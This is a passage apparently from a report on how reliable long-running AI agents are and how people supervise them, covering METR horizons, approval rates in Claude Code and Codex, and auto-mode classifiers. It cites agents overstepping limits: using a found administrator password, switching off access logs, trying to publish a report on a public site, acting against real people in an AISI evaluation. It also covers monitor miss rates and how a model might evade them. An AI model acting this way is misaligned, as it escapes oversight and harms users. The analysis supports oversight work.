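A constant failure rate would make reviews easier to plan, because every hour of work would carry the same risk. The simple model of spoiled work used earlier assumed a constant rate. There is strong evidence that the rate differs between tasks, but it is much less clear whether it changes during a task.

METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to its 50% horizon. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, six attempts at a task would all end the same way only about 3% of the time. So failure depends on the particular task as well as on its length.

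This limits how much a second attempt helps. If each attempt independently had a 50% chance of success, two attempts would have a 75% chance of at least one success. With METR's three groups of tasks, and a 50% chance on the mixed ones, that figure is only 58%. Somebody would also have to recognise which attempt had worked.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord, treats task length as a difficulty rating, similar to a chess rating, and explains the data about as well as Ord's model. In its simplest form, an agent with horizon h has an h / (h + t) chance of completing a task of length t, which is METR's curve with b equal to 1. An agent with a 10-hour horizon then has a 1 in 4 chance on a 30-hour task, while Ord's model gives it 1 in 8. On this view, agents may fail more often on longer tasks because those tasks are harder, rather than because the risk of failure accumulates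 as they work.

Ord has since changed his mind about the constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall with time. For every AI model, the best fit had a falling rate, which would make agents better at very long tasks than the half-life model predicts but worse at short ones. Their 99% horizons would therefore probably be shorter. The Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's, although the two fitted the data about equally well. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

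But a falling curve does not show that agents become safer as they work. Ord had noted in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curve. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are of an easy kind with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are of a hard kind with a half-life of 1 hour. (These figures are invented.)

| Human time | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
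|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 50% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 92% | 25% | 58% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% |
| 8 hours | 71% | Under 1% | 36% |

The failure rate is constant within each kind of task, but the average success rate falls much more slowly than any single constant failure rate would allow. An agent with such a rate and 73% success at one hour would succeed 8% of the time at eight hours. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of this shape, however well METR measured it, could never rule out a failure rate that rises during each task.

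Running an agent on the same task several times gives more information. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally demanding two-hour task. The two short runs are safer if the rate rises as the agent works, and riskier if it falls, because the agent goes through the risky early stage twice.

Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence that the rate falls. For all five of the strongest models in METR's older data, the results suggested that the rate rises at least some of the time. Merlet Echavarría, whom Zhao cites, had found that requiring four successes out of four runs shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4. On Zhao's assumptions, if the rate were constant, the same requirement would shorten it by a factor of 4.

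The evidence for a rising rate is fragile, though. In METR's newer data, it disappears for each of the ten strongest models if the analysis uses only tasks on which METR timed people. Zhao also suggests another explanation, that longer tasks may become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

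The difference matters when an agent has made a good start. In the invented example, an agent that has worked correctly for 4 hours is probably on an easy task, and its chance of getting through another 4 hours is 79%, compared with 45% for the first 4. A good start is therefore some reason to leave an agent alone for longer, but only if somebody has checked that the work so far is correct. It is a weaker reason if errors become more likely as the work builds up.

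### When 50% is enough

The success rate a team needs depends mostly on whether anyone will check the result. Suppose a task would take an employee 10 hours, at $100 an hour, and an agent's attempt costs $50. Checking the result takes an hour and catches every failure. If the agent failed, the employee then does the task by hand. If nobody checks, a failure eventually costs the company $11,000.

With a check, the agent costs $150 per task plus $1,000 whenever it fails. This is cheaper than giving the task to the employee if the agent succeeds more than 15% of the time. Skipping the check saves $100 per task but adds $10,000 to the cost of each failure, so it saves money overall only if the agent succeeds more than 99% of the time.

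A 15% success rate can be enough to justify giving an agent a task, while leaving the same agent unchecked on that task can require at least 99%. The 50% horizon is a reasonable guide to whether to hand the work over. The 80% horizon is a safer guide than the 50% one to whether to leave the work unchecked, but it is still far too lenient here, since an agent given ten tasks of that length has only an 11% chance of completing all of them.

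Some tasks have results that can be checked almost automatically, such as those Zhou's team at Nuro leaves running overnight. The team can throw away a failed attempt in the morning, so an agent that fails half the time may still be worth running. Summarising a year of customer complaints has no such check, and a wrong summary can look as good as a right one.

A better success rate doesn't always mean fewer unnoticed failures. Suppose an agent fails 20 tasks in 100 and people notice 18 of the failures. Its successor fails only 5 in 100, but those failures are subtler and people notice 3. People miss two failures from each agent, even though the newer one can complete much longer tasks at any given success rate.

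### Failing and doing harm

An agent can also fail harmlessly, or complete its task and still do harm. Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up a slow report on its customers.

| | No harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| The task succeeds | The report runs faster | The report runs faster because the agent switched off the log of who views customer records |
| The task fails | The agent says it could not find a way, and the company discards its work | The agent gives up after deleting data that the report needed |

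A time horizon depends only on how many attempts fall in each row, so it would not change if every success moved from the left column to the right one.

An agent can honestly meet the criteria that METR's scoring programs check and still damage something the criteria don't mention. Because the tasks are self-contained, they usually involve no customers or colleagues for the agent to harm. Ord notes that the tasks involve no interaction with other agents and put few limits on resources, so an agent that used far more computing power than the job needed could still get full marks.

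An agent's success rate and the harm it does can rise together. An agent that cannot open a file might stop and report the problem, which counts as a failure. A more persistent agent might find an administrator's password in an old script, use it to open the file and finish the task. Using the password raises the agent's success rate, but the user would probably have forbidden it.

A high success rate cannot justify long unsupervised periods where an agent has access to something valuable. Even if the agent really did complete 99% of month-long tasks, that rate would not measure how often it exposes private data or changes systems it was not supposed to touch. A team would need a separate count of harmful actions, in successful runs as well as failed ones. Someone has to examine what the agent did along the way to get that count, because the finished report of a successful run may look perfect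 even if the agent caused harm.

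## How often people check agents in practice

Few companies publish how often anyone examines an agent's work. Most available figures instead count things that are easier to log, such as approvals, interruptions or new instructions. These figures show that many users of Claude Code and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, now approve far fewer actions individually.

### Turns, approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

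The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's February 2026 autonomy study, which combined data from the company's public API and Claude Code. The API, through which customers' own software uses Claude, covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could only examine actions one at a time because it cannot link them into sessions. It could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but Claude Code is a single product used overwhelmingly for programming. For privacy reasons, researchers could not read customers' sessions, so Claude classified them, and Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where possible.

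The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45, but only one turn in a thousand lasts that long. A typical session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's later study of 400,000 sessions, so a turn that long comes up about once in 250 sessions.

The median turn length is a poor guide to how much work goes unsupervised, because a rare long turn can contain much of the work. If 99 turns last a minute each and one lasts 99 minutes, the median is one minute, but half of the agent's running time is one unsupervised stretch.

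People changed how they supervised Claude Code as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that new users approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

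That is plausible, but the approval data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had therefore averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have worked differently from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Users corrected Claude or supplied missing technical context in only about 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users also stopped it because they had enough help to continue alone. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform Claude in only about 3% of turns.

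Interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If staff interrupt about as often as other users, most of these interventions must be something other than interruptions, probably follow-up prompts. The amount of work in a session can also change. If the average session grew from 2 to 3 human-equivalent hours (invented figures) over the same period, interventions would have fallen by 59% per hour, compared with 39% per session.

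On the public API, people seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may also come more often from experienced users. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, for example when a customer's software gave the agent a user's message to moderate. People counted as involved also may not have checked the agent's work, since someone can give a new instruction without looking at what the agent did with the last one. However, customers may review the finished work in systems that Anthropic cannot see.

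### When the agent stops to ask

An agent can create a checkpoint itself by asking a question. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. As tasks became more complex, its questions increased faster than the interruptions did.

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their work with coding agents. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent more often than it asked for clarification. Users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the final code the agent had written, while the agent asked for clarification in about 3%.

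The two studies may have counted questions differently. Anthropic had Claude classify why each turn stopped, while Baumann and colleagues give the example of a call to Claude Code's question tool. Counting only such calls would miss questions the agent asks in ordinary text. The studies also had different users. About 16% of the sessions in SWE-chat come from the company that makes the recording tool, and the rest from the tool's early adopters.

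Neither result shows whether agents ask at the right moments. Suppose an agent misunderstands 10 of 100 requests and asks about 6. If all 6 are ones it misunderstood, it has caught most of its misunderstandings. If only 1 is, it has missed 9 and interrupted the user unnecessarily 5 times. The agent asks equally often in both cases, so a researcher would have to judge separately which requests needed a question.

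Agents may ask too few questions. Users objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting that it had failed. That is about 15 times the rate at which the agent asked questions. The exact figure is uncertain because a language model labelled the objections, and a question would not have prevented all of them.

The objections are also some of the best evidence that people look at what agents produce. Users objected about as often when the agent had written nearly all of the final code as when they had written it themselves. The true rate of objections could be higher, because the recording tool saves only sessions that lead to committed code, so it misses those where the user gave up on the agent's work entirely.

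### Switching off approvals

Many Claude Code users had stopped approving individual actions before Anthropic made auto mode the default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing permission for shell commands, which can run programs and move or delete files. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Some of these permissions covered every shell command, but far more covered any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

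When a user gives an agent standing permission for a kind of action, that single decision replaces all later approvals for it. Someone who allowed the agent to run Python programs in March may not see another request about them for the rest of the year, even if the agent can do much more with Python by December.

People seem to pay more attention to plans than to permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests. Baumann and colleagues also found that when users interrupted a turn, the agent's last step was to present a finished plan 14.7% of the time, though such steps make up only 0.1% of all agent steps. Counting every approval as one checkpoint therefore gives too much weight to permission requests, which people examine less.

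On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Claude Code returns to manual approvals if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Claude can also ask the user directly when the classifier blocks something.

Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode, but the figure is hard to interpret because she doesn't explain how Anthropic measured it. She published it a week before the default changed, so it mostly covers people who had chosen auto mode or whose employers had. These people may already have had longer tasks for the agent. Removing the prompts would also lengthen the time between interruptions, even if people kept checking finished work as before.

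OpenAI has seen an even larger fall in human approvals. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode of Codex in which a second agent decides whether the first may act outside its sandbox, a restricted area where it can work freely. Sessions in this mode stop for human approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval. The mode already accounts for most use of Codex's desktop app inside OpenAI, measured by the amount of text the models process.

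In an example illustrating the change, 9,280 of 10,000 Codex actions stay inside the sandbox and need no approval. Under the old rules, each of the other 720 would have stopped Codex until a person answered. Now a reviewing agent approves 713 of them and rejects 7. After four of the rejections, Codex finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stops and asks the user.

At these rates, a job of 100 actions used to have about seven approvals, plus a look at the result if the user bothered. Now it has almost no approvals, but the user may still look at the result. The number of checkpoints has therefore fallen from about eight to one, which is much less than a 200-fold drop.

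### Agents that stop after a few steps

Other businesses seem to supervise their agents much more closely than people supervise the longest Claude Code runs. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents about how many steps their systems take before a person has to intervene. 68% of the systems took at most ten steps, and 47% took fewer than five.

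The survey ran from July to October 2025, so it is over a year old and predates the agents that can finish a week's work. It drew 306 valid responses, of which 86 concerned systems in production or pilot use, and the question about steps had 60 answers. Even a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and this sample wasn't random. The researchers recruited through an AI conference, an online course and their own professional networks. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

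The survey is still valuable because it covers finance, corporate services and healthcare as well as programming. The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, 16 of which had their agents follow a sequence of tasks laid out in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always checks coverage first, then medical necessity, then risks. Teams said they deliberately limited their agents because they found it hard to make them reliable.

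These results don't really conflict with Anthropic's. Claude Code typically takes about 10 actions per prompt, which is about as long as the stretches in the survey. Only its rare turns of 45 minutes or more look so different. The survey also counts every system equally, whether it has hundreds of users or a million, so a few heavily used agents could do most of the work with far less supervision than the typical system gets.

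### What the figures show about checkpoint density

Several of these sources allow a rough estimate of how many actions an agent takes for each contact with a person.

| Source | Contact with a person | Actions per contact |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code | A prompt | About 10 |
| Baumann and colleagues, several coding agents | A prompt | About 9 |
| Pan and colleagues, deployed systems | A required intervention | At most 10 in 68% of systems |
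| Trębacz and colleagues, Codex with manual approval | An approval | About 14 |
| Trębacz and colleagues, Codex with automated review | An approval | About 3,300 |

In ordinary interactive work, a person gives the agent a new instruction about every ten actions. In Anthropic's later study, Claude took about 5 actions per prompt when the user was a novice at the task and 12 when the user was an expert. When Claude made most of the planning decisions, it took about 16.

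Users may send a prompt without looking at the previous result, so not every prompt is a full checkpoint. Baumann and colleagues' sample gives a rough minimum for how often users looked. They interrupted or objected about half the time, presumably after looking at something, which implies at least one look about every 17 actions among people who were at the keyboard.

But these figures leave out much of the work that people supervise least. Both of Anthropic's studies of Claude Code sessions cover only interactive use, and the company says non-interactive use, such as jobs started by a script, is a substantial share of activity. The average density across all agent work is therefore probably lower than the table suggests.

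Telemetry from the jellyfishresearch blog is too unclear to rely on, though it appears to fill part of this gap. In its data, people were involved for less than a third of the time in 83% of the longest Claude Code turns, compared with 9% of ordinary ones. But the blog defines a turn as the time between two human inputs, so it's unclear how a person could be involved during one. A few minutes of typing would also be a smaller share of a long turn than of a short one, even if people supervised both equally closely. The blog does not give its sample size.

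None of these sources measures reviews per human-equivalent hour. The closest is *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex that has data on hours but not on reviews. It used a language model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. If people still review results about once per prompt, these users now do fewer reviews per human-equivalent hour.

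The size of the increase is uncertain. The estimates come from 0.1% of individual users, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes them as "directional rather than exact". The percentages also count users rather than requests, so they would rise if people used Codex more, even if the share of long requests stayed the same. Someone who makes 500 requests a month is more likely to make at least one long one than someone who makes 50.

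Johnston and colleagues also found that the first prompt in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to contain a task that would take a person over an hour. People tend to hand over the largest piece first and then refine it. In a conversation with four prompts, most of the work can happen before the second, so human supervision may not be evenly spaced.

Running several agents at once spreads a person's attention further. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never did this in the week the researchers examined, but nearly 29% of users at OpenAI had five or more agents working simultaneously at some point. The median OpenAI employee's agents ran for 2.5 hours on 11 June, while agents used by employees at the 99th percentile had recently been running for about 71 hours a day in total. Reviewing 71 hours of work in an eight-hour day would leave less than seven minutes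 for each hour of work.

Approvals per action have clearly fallen, at least in coding tools whose users choose automated checks. People are also requesting longer tasks, and there is no evidence that they check each one more often, so reviews per human-equivalent hour have probably fallen too, though nobody has measured by how much.

### What a company would have to log

To measure checkpoint density in human-equivalent hours, a company would first have to estimate how long each task would take a person. It could have a model make the estimates, as OpenAI did, and check them by timing experts on a sample of tasks. The number of operations an agent performs would be a poor guide to the size of a task. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. If a person checks every 20 operations,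 an agent that struggles this way gets four checks for the same useful work that a successful agent completes with one.

The log would also need an entry for every human checkpoint, recording when it happened, what kind it was, what the person opened and what they decided. The entry should state whether the person could still undo the work, which means recording the agent's changes to outside systems. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two changed outside systems, by renaming a user account and sending a message to the wrong colleague. A reviewer with a list of those two changes could have found the problem much faster than one reading all 98 actions.

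Linking the records may be the hardest part, because an agent may hand work to other agents and a colleague may review the result the next day in different software. Anthropic cannot connect its API customers' actions into sessions, but a company that runs its own agents could attach the same task number to every record of a task. The tool behind Baumann and colleagues' data already links each session to the code it produced and identifies which lines the agent wrote. A company could also link the code reviews that follow.

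With such a log, it could calculate several checkpoint densities instead of one. Suppose a team's agents do 300 human-equivalent hours of work in a week, while people click through 240 approvals and carry out 30 reviews of plans or results. Counting both approvals and reviews, the team has almost one checkpoint per hour of work. Counting only reviews, it has one per 10 hours. If 25 of those reviews covered small jobs totaling 50 hours, the remaining 250 hours of work got five reviews, or one per 50 hours.

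## Approving actions beforehand or reviewing logs afterwards

At each of the 240 approvals in that team's week, a person can block a single action before the agent takes it. Someone reading the record in one of the 30 reviews can see what many actions add up to, but only after the agent has taken them.

### When each form can stop an error

Suppose an agent is about to send a customer file to an outside address. Under synchronous approval, the software pauses the agent and shows a person the command. If the person rejects it, the agent does not send the file. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) classifies the ways people can control agents and finds that only synchronous approval pauses the agent for a human decision.

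Under asynchronous review, the agent sends the file and keeps working. A reviewer who reads the log the next morning can see that the file went out, what the user had asked for, and whether the agent had sent other files the same way. The reviewer can limit the damage but can't get the file back.

| | Approval before the action | Review of the record |
|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | One proposed command or plan | The requests, actions and results of a whole run, or of many runs |
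| Does the agent wait? | Yes | No |
| When can a person stop an error? | Before it happens | After it happens, though perhaps before it spreads |
| What does waiting or delay cost? | Idle time | Harm already done, and work built on the error |

Detection delay is the time that passes, or the work done, between an error and its discovery. It can be long even when somebody reads every log promptly. If an agent makes a mistake at 10 p.m. and runs until 5 a.m., and its owner reads the log at 9 a.m., the delay is 11 hours. If the agent works eight times as fast as a person, 56 human-equivalent hours of work may depend on the mistake by the time the owner finds it.

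Reviewers can shorten the delay by reading logs while the agent is still running. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents in a cybersecurity evaluation took "sustained action against real people" that went beyond their task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it introduced real-time monitoring before resuming the evaluations. It also further restricted the agents' internet access, since monitoring alone might still be too slow.

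Approval has a different weakness, which is that the person sees only one action at a time. Suppose an agent asks to switch off a software test that it says is out of date, and a programmer reasonably agrees. Over a month, the agent makes 60 such requests to five programmers, and by the end a fifth of the tests are off. None of the programmers agreed to switch off that many, but someone reviewing the log could find the total with a simple count.

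Often a person can't judge even a single action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

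### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic tested how well people judge permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

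The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often their decisions differed, which is enough to calculate the rest of the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

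If either the classifier or the testers could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 5% of the commands that the classifier missed and 15% of the ones it caught, so they were a poor backup for it.

People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. Testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

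But fatigue can explain only part of the result, because even early in a session, testers let through about five of every six dangerous commands. Showing people fewer prompts would not be enough to make them good at judging commands like these.

The experiment has several limits. The testers worked in a test environment on projects that were not their own, so they had little to lose. A programmer might look harder at a command that could delete her own company's database. The study covers only one product and one style of prompt, and Anthropic, which ran the study, sells that product. The commands were "clearly dangerous", which may have made them easier for the classifier to catch than real mistakes. The experiment also gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier, and a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100%.

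The testers' 13.6% catch rate is a poor estimate of how often programmers catch dangerous commands in their own work. Still, programmers would have to catch more than six times as many as the testers did to match the classifier.

An independent experiment suggests that people can do much better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far.

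Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount. Problems were also common, at 7 in 18, whereas Anthropic's testers met one in a whole session, and people tend to miss problems they rarely see. However, some participants may have approved the lounge pass because they would have liked one. Together, the two studies suggest that how well people judge actions depends heavily on what the approval prompt includes and how often something is wrong.

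### How the automated check works

Auto mode sends only some actions to the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the user's rules apply first, so an action marked "ask" still prompts the user. Reading files and editing most project files need no check, partly because programmers can reverse such edits with version control. Most other actions, including most shell commands, go to the classifier.

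The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, omitting the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision. Because the classifier doesn't see tool results, hostile text on a web page can't influence it directly.

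In the version that article describes, the check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the same information more carefully. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also let through a larger share of dangerous actions. Of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the full check missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. With so few cases, the full check's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

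In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The user knows what she meant, which gives her a clear advantage over the classifier if she reads the approval prompt.

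When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. At Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next. A log review would have caught this only after the report was public.

After auto mode blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the next action. If nobody is there to ask, as in an automated job, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working.

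This fallback depends on the number of blocked actions, not on how serious they are. An agent that tries to delete a production database once and then does something harmless doesn't trigger it, though the user gets a notification. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so it can remove some checkpoints unrelated to dangerous commands.

Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's similar check for Codex caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overreached. They caution that the check does not guarantee security, and that a model hiding its intentions could still make a request that looks harmless.

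Not every automated check performs this well. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested several on tasks where an agent could damage files. One, TS-Guard, blocked at least one command in 87% of tasks but blocked the harmful command in only 9% of the dangerous tasks. A team that judged TS-Guard by how often it intervened would overestimate how well it prevents harm.

Anthropic describes its classifier as an improvement for the many people who would otherwise skip approvals, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully examines every action. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The 1,053-tester experiment does not contradict this advice, because it compares the classifier with a typical user.

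### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions.

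This evidence is useful because it comes from real projects, but users chose their mode rather than being randomly assigned one, and auto mode was not yet the default. People who chose auto mode may have been more experienced, or may have switched it off before sensitive work. If they kept manual approval for production databases, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if both forms of approval worked equally well.

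The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto-mode sessions.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Serious unrequested harm among flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Harmful sessions found | 63 | 72 |

Auto mode would then have more known harmful sessions, despite its much lower percentage. Anthropic doesn't give the number of flagged or total sessions, so readers can't rule this out from its figures. The figures are consistent with the experiment's result, but the experiment is stronger evidence that the classifier catches dangerous commands more often than people who click through prompts do.

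### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but 3% of permission requests. One explanation is that people judge better when the agent asks rarely and about larger choices. A plan arrives once, before the work starts, and shows what the agent is trying to achieve, whereas a permission request may follow dozens of others and concern a command whose purpose isn't obvious.

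Developers' reasons for stepping in fit this explanation. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 65% said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it is about to run a risky command. A misunderstanding is usually easier to spot in a plan than in a command.

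Even developers who review an agent's code carefully often seem to be less careful when they approve its commands. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The developers were describing their own habits, and the sample was not representative.

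Objecting to a plan achieves more than rejecting a single command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents are designed to look for another way when someone denies them permission. This helps if the user objected only to the method. If the user objected to the goal, the agent may propose a different command for the same purpose, and the user has to reject that one too.

But the difference between 3% and 39% could arise even if people judge plans no better than commands. Most commands are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Plans more often contain something a user wants to change, and some tools let people attach comments to a plan, so sending one back can be an ordinary step in drafting it. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands need changes, equally attentive reviewers would produce the rates Anthropic observed. To find out whether people judge plans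 better, a researcher would have to plant errors in both and count how many errors people catch in each.

Yan's results suggest that making approval prompts rarer is not enough on its own. In one version of the experiment, a model handled the routine actions and passed only 10 of the 18 actions to participants, including all 7 that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9% of the 7, no better than the 59.6% blocked by people who were asked about every action. A third group wrote standing rules first and then saw about 11 prompts each. They approved two thirds of the excessive actions that reached them, but Yan added participants to this group without random assignment, so its results are less comparable with those of the other groups.

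The experiment only reduced the number of prompts from 18 to 10, while a day of programming may involve hundreds, and participants still judged individual actions. Asking people about larger choices could therefore help even if asking slightly less often does not. The experiment also shows a limit of automated checks that escalate to people, since the model flagged every excessive action but people allowed nearly half of them.

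### What log review needs

Reviewing logs avoids the interruptions but takes more preparation, starting with a complete record. Ordinary security logs contain events such as a program starting or a file changing, which rarely show why the agent acted. OpenAI (2026) therefore also records the user's prompts, the agent's tool calls and their results, approval decisions, and which network connections the system allowed or refused. With these, a reviewer can tell whether an agent deleted a folder because the user asked it to or because the folder was in the way.

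The agent must also be unable to change the record. The self-driving laboratory described earlier has such a rule, and by default Claude Code's classifier blocks writing to the files that store its sessions.

A log provides a checkpoint only if someone is assigned to read it. Only 41 of the 203 developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions. At OpenAI, an AI system examines security alerts about Codex alongside the logs and sends its analysis to the security team, who decide whether the behaviour was expected, a harmless mistake or a real problem. This saves people from reading long outputs in full, but the team has to trust the system to identify what matters.

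The person reviewing the logs also needs the power to act on them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the work goes ahead, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what the system can do next. Log review could serve as an effective gate if the reviewer were able to stop the agent, withdraw its access or hold back a release.

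If people read only the work that an automated system flags, they won't see the problems it misses, so they should also read a random sample of the unflagged work. The sample has to be fairly large, because by the rule of three, a reviewer needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance of including at least one with a problem that affects 1 run in 50.

Small samples also give a poor estimate of how many defects reviewers catch. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 20 of 1,000 pieces of work have defects, so a random sample of 100 typically contains two. Missing one of them lowers a reviewer's measured catch rate from 100% to 50%. A team can get a better estimate by sampling more heavily from the kinds of work most likely to contain defects, then adjusting for the uneven sampling when it calculates the overall rate.

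*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a 2026 paper by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than the institute expected. Random samples may therefore matter more in future.

Finally, there must be a way to undo what the agent did. In another part of *Shall We Approve?*, agents worked without any approvals on a file system that let them reverse their own changes. The agent reversed something in 66 of 102 dangerous runs, and 3 of those 66 ended in harm. Of the 36 runs in which it reversed nothing, 33 ended in harm. The agents may have reversed changes mainly where the damage was easy to notice, so these figures don't prove that the undo function explains the whole difference in harm. They do show that it is of little use unless a human or an AI notices that something needs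 undoing.

A system can also combine approval with the ability to undo. In *Aegis OS* (2026), an agent works on an isolated copy of a project, and a person approves the changes once, before they reach the original. In scripted programming tasks of 30 tool calls, this reduced the number of prompts by 94%, to one per task. The agent doesn't wait during the work, and the person can still reject all of it before it takes effect. The test measured the number of prompts rather than errors caught, so it doesn't show how well a person would judge the combined changes. Emails and payments take effect as soon as the agent sends them, so an isolated copy can't contain them and they still need a check beforehand.

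## The cost of reviewing long agent work, and what reviewers miss

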